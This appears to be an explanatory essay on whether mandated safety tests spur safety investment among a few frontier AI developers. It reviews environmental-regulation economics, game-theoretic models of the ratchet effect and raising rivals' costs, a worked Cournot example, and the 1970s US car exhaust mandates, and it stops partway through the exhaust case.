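# Do mandated safety tests spur investment when there are only a few AI developers?

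## Safety standards, mandated tests and investment

A safety standard is a rule that sets how safe a product must be, or how its maker must build or check it. Cars, medicines and industrial chemicals are subject to such rules. A mandated evaluation is a safety test of a product that a law or regulator requires before or after a company releases it. Governments have begun to require such tests of frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they pose.

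It is an open question whether mandated safety tests lead AI developers to invest more in safety. Safety investment here means the money, staff, computing power or time that a company spends on making a product safer or measuring its safety. Supporters of mandated tests expect them to increase this investment, while critics expect more paperwork and a market that only the largest companies can afford to enter. In *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE argues that well-designed regulation can lower the risk of innovating and strengthen competition, while badly designed regulation diverts resources into compliance and entrenches the companies already in the market.

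Most of the evidence comes from industries with hundreds or thousands of firms, where researchers can compare firms under strict and lax rules and differences between individual firms average out. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one chief executive's change of mind can shift the industry's total investment. The same rules also tend to reach all of these companies at about the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The companies are also large enough to affect the rules. A developer might hold back an improvement for fear that the regulator would then tighten the standard (the ratchet effect), or support a costly test because competitors would find it harder to afford (raising rivals' costs).

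### What a rule can require

A performance standard sets a result and lets the producer choose the method. For example, it may limit the grams of nitrogen oxides a car can emit per kilometre. A design standard prescribes a particular device, method or procedure, such as a catalytic converter in every car. A standard is technology-forcing if producers cannot meet it with the technology available when the regulator sets it. California's 1990 rule requiring carmakers to offer zero-emission vehicles is one example. A performance standard can also be technology-forcing, since the term describes only how far the target lies beyond current practice.

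Economists generally prefer performance standards to design standards. Design standards restrict producers much more, as Tassey argued in *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (1999), while a minimum level of performance often gives competitors a starting point. For example, when a carmaker develops a new engine, it specifies the minimum lubrication the engine needs. Oil companies then compete on price at that level or sell a better oil.

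The preference has exceptions. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, a literature review from a Washington think tank, reports that California had to scale back its zero-emission rule because carmakers could not comply at a reasonable cost, whereas rules under the Clean Air Act of 1970 made power companies install scrubbers, devices that remove pollutants from smokestacks. The industry predicted bankruptcies, but engineers then developed relatively cheap scrubbers. So a design standard can spur improvement in the device it prescribes, but only up to a point. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, note that the older US rules gave power companies no reason to remove more than 90% of the sulphur dioxide from high-sulphur coal. In 1990 the government moved to tradable emission allowances, which gave companies a financial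 reason to cut each further ton. They switched to cleaner coal, and innovation followed in fuel blending and scrubbers.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum of AI regulation that runs from principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. A set protocol is in effect a design standard for the test, even if the developer can build the model however it likes. It gives developers certainty and makes enforcement easier, but it can also go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. These drawbacks matter in AI, where, as Schuett and colleagues observe, many safety practices are still new.

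Testing laws also differ in what they require after the test. Under a duty to test only, a company must run the test but may release the product whatever the result. Under a duty to publish, it must also make the results public, so customers, investors, journalists and rivals can see them. Under a duty to pass, it cannot release the product until the product reaches a threshold.

Publishing results can change firms' behaviour even when no threshold is set. Since the late 1980s a US law has required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year. Porter and van der Linde (1995) write in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that by the mid-1990s the reports covered more than 20,000 plants and some 320 chemicals, and that reporting often led to improvement although the law demanded no reduction. Ambec and colleagues cite a study which found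 that the firms whose share prices fell most after the first publication later cut their emissions most. This worked partly because investors could compare companies' tonnages. Readers cannot compare AI developers' results in this way if each developer designs its own tests. Agreed test methods help, and Tassey argues more generally that without them buyers and sellers of complex products dispute whether performance claims are true.

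### What counts as investment

People use "investment" to mean four different things in arguments about safety rules. A mandate can raise one and lower another, so a claim that regulation "increases investment" means little unless the speaker specifies which one.

| Kind of investment | What it pays for at an AI developer | Usual measures | Main weakness of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on safer products | Training methods and safeguards that make a model less dangerous | R&D spending, patents, research staff | Company totals rarely separate safety from other research |
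| Measurement | Test design, evaluators, computing power for running tests | Testing staff and budgets, days of testing | More tests do not make the model safer unless someone acts on the results |
| Compliance paperwork | Lawyers, documentation, filings | Surveys of compliance cost, legal and policy staff | Companies that oppose a rule may overstate its cost |
| Total investment in the industry | New models, data centres, new companies | Capital spending, total R&D, market entry, launch delays | It moves for many reasons besides regulation |

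The simplest way mandated tests could reduce investment in safety is by drawing on a fixed budget. Someone who can design a good test for dangerous capabilities could probably also research how to remove them, but in the weeks before a deadline will work only on the test. Stewart (2010), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, sets out the classical view that regulation imposes costs and so leads firms to move spending away from innovation. Blind and Münch (2024), in *The interplay between innovation, standards and regulation in a globalising economy*, quote Stewart's hypothetical example of a financial reporting rule that causes a firm to shift resources from its research division to its internal auditors.

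A mandated test can also increase investment, because it may reveal a fault that the company then pays to fix. Blind and Münch review a study of food safety rules in China, which found that firms spent more on both compliance and new technology after the rules took effect. But Ambec and colleagues report that stricter air and water rules tended to divert investment at US paper mills from productivity to pollution control. In the power industry of the 1970s, air pollution rules raised the average age of equipment, probably because they were stricter for new plants than for old ones. Spending on pollution control could therefore rise while investment in modern plants slowed. A test that applied only to new AI models would similarly give developers a reason to keep old ones in service.

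Results also depend on how innovation is measured. Ambec and colleagues summarise a 1997 study in which the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer compared US industries' spending on pollution control with their innovation. A 1% rise in pollution control costs was associated with a 0.15% rise in R&D spending, but the study found no statistically significant link with the total number of patents. Later researchers who counted only environmental patents did find a positive link.

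Companies also file patents to block competitors. Blind and Münch examined 26 high-income countries between 1998 and 2018 and found that deregulation was associated with more patents but not with more R&D spending. They attribute this to established companies using patents to replace the protection that regulation had given them. They infer this from national averages, and it concerns product market rules in general, not safety tests. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a patent count as a count of useful inventions. Patent counts are an even weaker measure for AI safety, since a developer can greatly improve its tests or safeguards without patenting anything.

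Staff numbers are a closer measure of what a developer does, although job titles are easy to change and a "safety" team may be mostly people who write documents. The seniority of the staff can matter as much as their number. After the United States introduced tradable sulphur allowances, responsibility for emissions at power companies passed from engineers and chemists to senior executives such as financial vice presidents, who treated the allowances as assets.

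Delay is the hardest measure to interpret, because a company that launches two months late may have spent the time repairing the product or waiting for approval. Studies of ISO 9001, a widely used standard for quality management, have produced mixed findings. In *Standards and innovation*, a review for the standards body ISO, Blind (2022) reports that the standard sometimes harmed product innovation, particularly by lengthening the time firms took to bring new products to market. Yet almost half of the studies found no effect on product innovation.

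Compliance costs are also an imperfect measure of how strict a rule is, though many studies use them as one. An old factory may pay more than a new one under the same rule. Forecasts made before a rule takes effect tend to be too high, partly because they don't account for innovation. When the sulphur trading law passed, analysts expected an allowance to cost $300 to $600 a ton or more in the first phase. Porter and van der Linde give the actual range as $170 to $250.

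### The Porter hypothesis and its critics

That gap between forecast and outcome is part of the evidence for the Porter hypothesis, the best-known optimistic theory of regulation. According to the hypothesis, named after the Harvard economist Michael Porter, well-designed regulation can induce innovation that partly or fully offsets the cost of compliance, and sometimes more than offsets it.

Porter and van der Linde observe that firms have limited attention and poor information, and so overlook profitable improvements. They argue that a strict rule forces managers to look for them, makes the return on a clean investment more certain, and prevents competitors from gaining ground by avoiding the investment. The rule needs to be strict because a lax one encourages firms to treat pollution cheaply at the end of the pipe, whereas a demanding one may lead them to redesign the process. The regulator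 should also leave the method to industry, encourage continuous improvement and keep uncertainty low. Emission limits meet only some of these conditions. Porter and van der Linde prefer them to prescribed technologies, but think that they too tend to preserve the status quo until the next revision, and favour taxes or tradable permits where possible.

Their evidence is mostly case studies. When regulators required Dow Chemical to close some wastewater ponds, the company redesigned its process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. A study of 29 chemical plants looked at 181 measures to reduce waste at the source and found only one that raised net costs.

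Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such offsets are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of pollution control. *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, gives their figures: the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, against estimated offsets of less than $2 billion. They added that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms, it would be hard not to find some that had gained. They also contacted companies from the case studies. Officials at Dow and three other companies each described environmental protection as a significant net cost, whatever they had saved on particular projects. The 181 waste-reduction measures may have the same selection problem, since plants had chosen to adopt them.

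Ambec and Barla also restate a theoretical objection, that the hypothesis requires firms to ignore profitable opportunities systematically. If a cleaner process saves money, a company should not need a law to make it adopt the process. Some later theorists answer that managers put off projects whose costs come now and whose benefits come later. Others assume that firms do maximise profit, but argue that the market fails. If competitors can copy part of what a company learns from its research, every company will do too little research, and a rule that binds them all may leave them all better off. This second answer seems more promising for AI, because when a developer publishes a better safeguard, its rivals can use it for free.

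Ambec and colleagues distinguish three versions of the Porter hypothesis: weak (regulation spurs innovation), strong (the innovation more than pays for the regulation) and narrow (flexible rules spur more innovation than prescriptive ones). They conclude that the evidence supports a positive link between environmental regulation and innovation, though its strength varies. The strong version has less support. In a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries, those that saw regulation as severe innovated more, and that innovation improved their business performance, but not by enough to offset the direct cost of the rules. In the same survey, performance standards led to more innovation than prescribed technologies did.

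In 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year. In the third and fourth years, they raised it by more than the initial loss. The gains were larger in sectors with heavy exposure to outside competition, and ITIF lists a competitive industry among 12 conditions that make an innovative response more likely. This suggests that similar gains may be less likely in an industry with very few producers, though a few companies can still compete hard.

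For a mandate to draw money into AI safety, only the weak version needs to be true. The public may want the safety even if the developer never earns back the cost. The strong version matters because a company that profits from safety will keep investing beyond what the rule requires. But the strong version is more plausible for pollution than for AI safety. Porter and van der Linde regard pollution as wasted material, so in their view cutting it tends to save money. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon recovers no raw materials. Tests for unreliable behaviour may well improve the product that customers buy, so any gains that offset the cost of compliance would most likely come from them.

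### Formal standards and regulation in uncertain markets

The studies of pollution mostly concern established industries with familiar technology. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) examines how regulation and formal standards relate to firms' innovation efficiency at different levels of market uncertainty. Innovation efficiency is roughly how much innovation a firm gets for the resources it puts in. Governments write and enforce regulation, while industry representatives and other interested parties agree formal standards by consensus in recognised bodies. The data come from the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which asks firms about their innovation.

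Formal standards were associated with lower innovation efficiency where uncertainty was low and with higher efficiency where it was high. Regulation had the opposite associations.

Blind and colleagues base their expectations on information asymmetry and regulatory capture. A regulator that knows less than the firms it oversees may write rules that fit badly, and that risk grows as technology and demand become harder to predict. Firms know more, but influential ones can shape the rules in their own favor. Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam (2025), in *Standards and Innovation*, add that in volatile markets standards can give firms structure they otherwise lack. The result is a statistical association, however, and Blind writes in a later review for ISO that research on standards still has to progress from correlations to causes.

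Frontier AI looks like a highly uncertain market, so the German result, taken at face value, would favour tests that experts agree on in a standards body over tests that an agency writes alone. But the result concerns innovation efficiency, which measures neither how much a company invests nor safety. A developer could become more efficient at producing new models while its safety budget stayed flat. The association also comes from a broad survey of German firms and may not hold for a few very large companies, each of which may respond in its own way.

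The standards body would need enough people who understand the models and do not work for the companies that make them. In a large industry, producers with different interests can check one another on a committee. With only a few developers, the people best able to write the test may work for the companies that have to take it, so capture is a more serious worry than it was for the average German firm.

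Finally, regulation and formal standards would have to remain separate. In the European Union they often overlap, because legislators set the duty and leave much of the technical detail to standards bodies, so a company meets both at once. Schuett and colleagues recommend a different mixture for frontier AI. Regulators would begin with broad principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as their own expertise grows. The proposal assumes that developers are best placed to innovate on safety, although their incentives do not match the public interest. It also assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules for them. Judging those practices still requires access to the company and staff who can tell a serious test from a weak one.

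## How the number of producers changes the incentive to invest

A regulator that plans to tighten its rules as it learns gives companies a reason to control what it learns. Suppose it announces that in five years it will enforce a standard that no company can yet meet at a reasonable cost. If nobody has found a cheap way to meet the standard by then, enforcing it would do more harm than good, so the regulator will probably relax it. If somebody has, the regulator can enforce the standard or even raise it. Economists say such a regulator cannot commit to its standard. Companies can foresee this, so they consider how their results will affect the standard when they decide how much to invest.

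The ratchet effect gives a company a reason to hold back, since a tighter standard would take away part of what it gained from a cheaper method. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, 1995) compares this to prisoners of war who work hard at the start, show their captors how much they can do, and are given more work as a result. American carmakers had a similar opportunity to hold back in the 1970s. The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments required drastic cuts in car emissions, but *Establishing the State of the Art* (Vinsel) explains that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them. Whether they could meet them depended partly on how hard they had tried.

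Alternatively, a company may innovate and show the regulator the result, because a tighter standard would hurt its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave this strategy its name and points out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The strategy is also safer than a price war, because the firm doesn't have to lose money first and can profit even if its rivals stay in business. For instance, the appliance maker Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, which annoyed its competitor Maytag.

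### One producer compared with two

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, built a model that contains both motives. The regulator announces a standard, and firms then choose how much to spend on making compliance cheaper. The regulator looks at what they have achieved and revises the standard to whatever is best for society. Finally, the firms compete for customers. Each firm invests up to the point where

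own cost savings + gain from raising rivals' costs = loss from the ratchet effect + loss from rivals copying + cost of research

where each term is the effect of a little more innovation. A monopolist has no rivals, so it weighs its own savings only against the ratchet effect and the cost of research. Puller then solved the model numerically for one firm and for two, with a regulator that can commit to its first standard and with one that cannot.

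| Industry | Can the regulator commit? | Standard (share of pollution per unit removed) | Innovation by each firm | Share of the possible welfare gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | No | 0.77 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

If the regulator does not commit to a standard in advance, a monopolist stops innovating altogether, and the regulator sets a weaker standard in response. Two firms innovate almost as much as they would under a fixed standard. If one held back, its rival could innovate and prompt a stricter standard, leaving the firm that held back with higher costs than its rival.

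These numbers come from one set of assumptions about demand and costs, and Puller declines to generalise from them. The model also assumes that everyone has complete information. Puller leaves it to later researchers to look for the same behaviour in data.

Earlier work on carmakers reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modelled a technology-forcing standard set by a regulator that cannot commit. According to Puller, Yao found that an industry that chooses its investment jointly has reason to invest too little if the regulator does not know how much the industry could achieve. The models differ because Yao treats the carmakers as a single decision-maker. They therefore behave like a monopolist, and no firm can gain at another's expense.

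### A worked example

A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows how the balance between the two motives shifts as the number of firms grows.

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product with no production costs, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. One firm, the leader, can develop a new safety method. If it does so openly, the regulator sees that the method works and requires every firm to reach the same level of safety. Compliance then costs the leader 6 per unit and each rival 10. If the leader hides the method, the regulator adds no requirement and costs stay at zero.

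A firm with unit cost c earns (price − c) on each unit. It expands until one more unit would lower the price by enough to cancel the gain, which happens when its output equals price − c. Its profit is therefore its output squared. Solving for all n firms together gives an output of

(100 − n × own cost + sum of rivals' costs) / (n + 1)

Before the standard, every firm earns (100/(n+1))². Afterwards the leader earns ((100 − 6n + 10(n−1))/(n+1))².

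| Number of firms | Leader's profit before | Leader's profit after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,209 | −291 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 1,067 | −44 |
| 3 | 625 | 650 | +25 |
| 4 | 400 | 449 | +49 |
| 6 | 204 | 265 | +61 |
| 7 | 156 | 218 | +61 |
| 10 | 83 | 140 | +57 |

A firm would hide the method if the market had only one or two firms, and reveal it if there were three or more. The gain peaks at six or seven firms and then declines, because each firm's market share becomes so small that an advantage over rivals is worth less.

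The general condition follows from the formula for output. Call the leader's compliance cost a and each rival's b. The leader gains if (n−1)b is greater than na, or

b/a > n/(n−1)

With two firms, the rival's cost must be more than twice the leader's. This threshold falls to 1.5 times with three firms, 1.33 with four and 1.11 with ten. The ratio in the example is 1.67, which is too low with two firms but high enough with three, so the result changes between them. For a monopolist, no ratio is high enough.

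In Puller's model, two firms were enough to keep innovation going, but the regulator would impose a fairly strict standard even if nobody innovated. A firm could therefore save on compliance costs by innovating. In the worked example, the standard results from the leader's own discovery, so the leader is more tempted to hide that discovery.

The leader must also recover the cost of its research. If developing the method cost 30, a firm in a three-firm market would no longer develop it, while a firm in a four-firm market still would. Competition makes recovering the cost harder because it leaves less profit to pay for research. Fang and Denrell (2021) note in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* that more firms in a Cournot market mean lower profits for the industry. In the example, total profit before the standard falls from 2,500 with one firm to 826 with ten. ITIF's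 conditions include both a competitive industry and firms with resources to spare, and the two conflict beyond some number of firms.

Part of the leader's gain comes from customers, because the standard raises the price from 25 to 31.50 when there are three firms. Whether the public benefits depends on how much the extra safety is worth.

### Copying and licensing

The leader gains only if its rivals have to pay more than it does. If they could copy its method for free, every firm would pay 6 per unit, and with three firms, the leader would lose about 73 by revealing it. Even partial copying would eliminate this leader's gain if it lowered rivals' costs to 9.

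Puller found the same pattern. Each of the two firms chose an innovation level of 0.08 when none of its technology leaked to the other, half that when 40% leaked, and zero when 80% leaked. An AI developer that publishes a safeguard therefore can't expect a stricter rule to give it much advantage over rivals.

Licensing has the opposite effect. The leader could charge each rival up to 4 per unit for the method, the difference between 10 and 6. Rivals would be no worse off than without a licence, and the leader would collect the fees on top of its own sales. With two firms, the leader would then gain about 71 instead of losing 44.

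The oil company Unocal tried something like this in California. In 1990 it applied for a patent on cleaner-burning petrol. The next year it showed the state's air regulator that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply, and the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the patent. Unocal announced in 1995 that it would collect royalties, and courts later allowed it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Unocal had concealed its plans in order to influence the standard. Licensing can therefore reward investment in safety, but it also gives a company a reason to steer the regulator towards its own method even when a better one exists.

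### Unequal firms and other kinds of competition

The example assumes one leader and a group of rivals that are equally bad at complying. If instead two of three firms can comply at a cost of 6 and only the third must pay 10, each of the two lower-cost firms would lose about 25 from the standard. A firm's gain depends on the average cost of all its rivals, so a single weak competitor may not be enough to make a strict rule attractive. If the leading AI developers are about equally good at safety, none of them has much to gain from such a rule.

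Large differences between firms also affect the regulator. In further simulations, Puller kept one firm's compliance costs low and gradually raised the other's. At first the regulator relaxed the standard to protect competition (the laggard problem), and the stronger firm had almost no reason to innovate more. When the gap was wide, the stronger firm innovated heavily, and the regulator set a standard so strict that the weaker firm left the market. When the gap was wider still, the regulator chose not to regulate at all. The US Department of Energy faced a similar choice in 1998, when it worried that requiring refrigerators to be as efficient as the best maker's would create antitrust problems.

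The effect also depends on whether the cost is fixed or rises with output. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the theory has traditionally dealt with costs that rise with output. A safety test of an AI model is mostly a fixed cost, since a company runs it once per model however many customers the model has. In a Cournot market, a fixed cost doesn't change any firm's output or the price as long as all the firms stay. The leader benefits only if the cost drives a competitor out or stops a new one from entering. In the example, when one of three firms leaves, the profit of each remaining firm rises from 625 to 1,111. So an expensive test may reward a developer mainly by reducing the number of its competitors, which is a poor way to encourage investment in safety if the aim is to keep several producers in the market.

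Competition on price also changes the result. If two firms sold identical products and undercut each other, both would start with no profit. Once the standard took effect, the leader could charge just under 10, take the whole market and earn about 360. Two firms would then be enough to make revealing the method worthwhile. Real products are rarely identical, so most industries probably lie between this case and Cournot competition.

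### A regulator that commits in advance

The number of firms has a very different effect if the regulator will impose the standard whatever happens. Firms without the method then pay 10 per unit, and the leader pays 6. Developing the method raises a monopolist's profit by 184, but the gain falls to 167 with two firms, 144 with three and 125 with four. A monopolist gains most because it sells more and so saves on more units. Competition therefore matters most for investment when the regulator can't credibly commit to imposing the standard.

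In *Permits, Standards, and Technology Innovation*, Montero (2002) studied two firms under rules that stay fixed whatever the firms achieve. Research directly reduces a firm's own cost of compliance. It also has a strategic effect through the rival's response. Under a standard, a firm that lowers its costs can produce more, and its rival cuts back. Under tradable permits, the firm's research also lowers the price of permits, which makes compliance cheaper for the rival and encourages the rival to expand.

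In Montero's numerical example, the incentive to invest before any research was 0.59 under a limit on emissions per unit of output, 0.44 under a cap on each firm's total emissions, 0.40 with auctioned permits and 0.10 with permits that the regulator gave away. When demand was very sensitive to price, the strategic effects became small and the four incentives were nearly equal. In perfectly competitive markets, the per-unit limit gave the weakest incentive. Standards can give firms more reason to innovate than permits when producers are few, which qualifies the usual preference for permits that Porter and van der Linde share. The result depends on firms competing through output. If they compete through prices, the ranking becomes more favourable to permits.

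Committing to a rule is hard because a later government can change it. Two of ITIF's conditions would make a promise believable. Higher authorities must be unlikely to force the regulator to relax its rules, and industry must expect the rules to become stricter over time.

Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné propose the threat of regulation as a substitute. In their model, a single domestic firm is developing a cleaner technology in two stages, and the government may impose a strict standard at any time before the firm finishes. If early regulation would be costly for the firm, a suitable probability of regulation makes it worthwhile for the firm to invest, and the government lowers that probability after the firm completes the first stage. The government has no reason to go back on this policy later. But the more it values having a successful domestic technology, the less likely the firm is to develop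 one, because the firm can expect the government to wait. Governments that see their AI developers as national assets may face the same problem.

But a fixed rule isn't always best. In Puller's simulations with moderately unequal firms, innovation was higher when the regulator could not commit, because the stronger firm had more to gain from pushing the standard up. *Considering how many firms can meet pollutant standards can spur green tech* describes a model by Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf (2020) in which the regulator becomes more likely to tighten a standard as more firms can meet it. This encouraged firms to develop new technology more effectively than a regulator that ignored what the industry could do. An aggressive version of the policy led more firms to adopt a technology once it existed, but under intense competition it could discourage them from developing it. In an industry of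 three, a single firm's success raises the share that can comply from zero to a third, so each firm has far more influence over such a regulator than in an industry of fifty.

### Outside suppliers

A producer can suppress a compliance method only if nobody else will find it. *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries* (Heyes, 1995) models one polluting firm and one outside engineering company, both trying to invent a better way to meet the regulator's standard. If only the outsider succeeds, it rents the technology to the polluter. It can charge more after the regulator tightens the standard, so it wants the regulator to do so quickly. The polluter invests more when the outsider does, because it would rather own the technology than rent it.

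In the worked example, if an outsider develops the method and charges a monopolist 4 per unit for it, the monopolist's total cost is 10 per unit. It then earns 2,025, compared with the 2,209 it would earn with its own method. A monopolist that would have hidden the method now has a reason to develop it first.

Heyes also asks how long the regulator should wait before tightening the standard after a discovery. A delay works somewhat like a patent, since the polluter keeps the whole benefit of its invention for a time. But a delay also makes the outsider's research less valuable, so the outsider does less of it, which reduces the pressure on the polluter. A delay can therefore increase or reduce the polluter's own research, and either way the public waits longer for the improvement.

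There is some evidence that rules draw in new suppliers. In *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, Gessner found that when the stringency of emission standards rose by one percentage point, a carmaker became 0.46 percentage points more likely to start buying from firms with expertise in low-emission technology. The standards also changed the direction of existing suppliers' innovation. So an industry with few producers can have many potential innovators. In AI, these might include companies that build testing tools or safeguards, if developers give them enough access to the models to do useful work.

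### What a regulator learns from several firms

When there are several producers, the regulator can also compare their costs. A regulator that sets a monopolist's price according to its costs gives the monopolist little reason to reduce them. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that the price a firm receives should depend on the costs of other, identical firms. Each firm then keeps the savings from cutting its own costs and bears the loss if they rise. In the model, every firm chooses the level of cost reduction that is best for society. Medicare, the US health programme, uses a similar method when it pays hospitals a set rate for each type of case.

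The same idea could weaken the ratchet effect in safety regulation. If a regulator based each company's standard on what the others had achieved, a company's own improvement would not raise its target. The regulator cannot make this comparison for a monopolist, and can make only a rough one with two or three firms, because a difference in results may reflect different products or luck. Shleifer extended the scheme to firms that are not identical, but only where the regulator can observe the differences. Among AI developers, observing them again depends on agreed test methods.

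The comparison also fails if the firms agree to hold back together, which is easier to arrange when there are fewer firms to persuade and monitor. In the worked example with three firms, the leader gains 25 from revealing its method, but each rival loses 163. The industry loses 300 overall, so the rivals could afford to pay the leader to keep quiet. The firms' relative size also matters. Fang and Denrell cite older research in which one firm with a large market share made collusion easier.

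Joint research can save companies from duplicating work, but it can also hide an agreement to go slowly. Puller argues that this danger is smaller if members remain free to do their own research, as some oil companies did alongside a joint programme on cleaner petrol. Forbidding cooperation can also do harm. From 1969, a legal settlement barred American carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, and Vinsel writes that this deprived the regulator of information just as it needed to judge what was feasible.

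Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, argue that more competition can leave a regulator knowing less. In their model, a regulator must decide whether to approve a new technology that may be harmful. The firms know how good their products would be, but can only make recommendations. One firm, the incumbent, earns money from the existing technology. The others earn nothing unless the regulator approves the new one, so they recommend it whenever they expect to win the market, even if it would do harm. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from their recommendations.

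The incumbent is more believable because it has something to lose. If it is the only firm, it recommends the new technology exactly when the technology is an improvement. With competitors, it does so only if it also expects to win the new market. In the model, each firm is equally likely to have the best new product, so the incumbent's chance of winning is one in two with two firms and one in four with four. As the number of firms grows, the incumbent recommends fewer good technologies, and a cautious regulator approves fewer of them. Above some number of firms, the regulator expects the best product to be good enough to approve by default, but it then also approves more harmful ones.

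Callander and Li use advanced AI as one of their examples, but their result concerns approval. They take the innovation as given, so the result doesn't show that competition reduces investment. They also exclude cases where firms can give the regulator hard information about outcomes. A safety test that an outsider can repeat would provide some of that information, so the regulator would depend less on the companies' recommendations.

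## Exhaust limits and airbags in the US car industry

In 1970 the US government gave carmakers two technology-forcing mandates. Congress required them to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by 90%, and a new safety agency required them to protect people in a crash even if they weren't wearing seat belts. General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler, the three largest American carmakers, fought both rules. By 1975 most new cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, but airbags did not become mandatory until 1997.

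Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call the regulation of exhaust and airbags in the US car industry almost an ideal natural experiment, because the same companies faced two new federal agencies at the same time. It offers a rare chance to compare how a few large producers responded to two mandates. But besides coming from different agencies, the mandates also posed different engineering problems, and a driver might pay extra for protection in a crash but gets almost no personal benefit from cleaner exhaust.

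### The exhaust limits of 1970

Carmakers had revised their estimates of what was possible once before, under pressure from outsiders. In 1963 California's legislature allowed the state to require exhaust controls on new cars within a year of finding practical devices at a reasonable cost. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process Characterizing the Development of the Three-Way ...*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, writes that carmakers told the state in March 1964 that they could not install such controls before the 1967 models. In June the state approved four devices, three of them catalytic converters from teams of outside companies. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models after all. In Heyes's model, firms respond this way when an outsider might otherwise own the technology.

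The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 went much further. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned that they could do "irreparable damage to the American economy". The table gives the original limits and what happened to them, based on *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007).

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | First model year | What happened |
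|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Postponed to 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Postponed to 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Relaxed to 1.0 from 1981, then 0.4 from 1994 |

The government postponed the limits in stages. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted one-year suspensions in 1973 and 1975, and Congress changed the dates in 1974 and 1977. Carmakers still had to reduce emissions in the meantime. The interim limits for 1975 models were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, about half the 1974 levels. The EPA chose them partly to encourage carmakers to use catalytic converters.

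### How the carmakers tried to comply

The carmakers chose different ways to meet the limits, but most relied at least partly on a catalytic converter. This canister in the exhaust system contains metals, such as platinum, that help turn pollutants into harmless gases. The first converters removed hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not nitrogen oxides, and lead in petrol damaged the converters.

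| Company | Approach | 1975 models with a converter |
|---|---|---|
| GM | Converter filled with coated pellets | All |
| Ford | Converter with a coated honeycomb block | 70% |
| Chrysler | "Lean-burn" engine that used less fuel for the same air, with converters where necessary | 75% |
| Honda | CVCC engine that burned fuel more completely | Not needed with this engine |

Honda's engine burned a rich fuel mixture in one part of the cylinder and a leaner one in the rest. In December 1972 the EPA certified that the engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. Ford and Chrysler got licences to build it, which weakened their case when they asked Congress the next year to freeze the 1974 limits for several years.

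GM weakened it further by testifying that converters were ready for the 1975 models. The company had commercial reasons to do so. One observer estimated in 1975 that GM had spent about $215 million developing converters. Its 1974 cars also had the worst fuel economy of any American maker's, and without converters, carmakers had to tune engines to run inefficiently to stay within the limits. GM told Congress that the fuel savings from a converter would offset its $150 price. A company that has paid for a safety technology can lose much of its investment if the government relaxes the rule, so it may end up defending a rule it once fought.

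Nitrogen oxides were a problem for Honda and Chrysler. These gases form at the high temperatures that usually accompany complete combustion, so it was hard to control them in the engines that were best at removing the other two pollutants. Chrysler cut its planned output of 1976 lean-burn cars from 200,000 to 65,000, and some observers blamed the uncertain rules more than technical difficulties. The limits were a performance standard, but one design came to dominate as they tightened. Dexter asks whether its success held back alternatives that might eventually have been better.

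That design was the three-way converter, which removes all three pollutants. It works well only if the engine gets about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. With more fuel, it stops removing hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide efficiently, and with less, it stops removing nitrogen oxides. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust therefore sends readings to a small computer, which adjusts the mixture. In early 1975 a GM vice president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California's air regulator announced results for four Volvos with three-way converters. The cars averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. All three figures were below the original 1970 limits, and the cars also used less fuel than Volvo's more polluting models.

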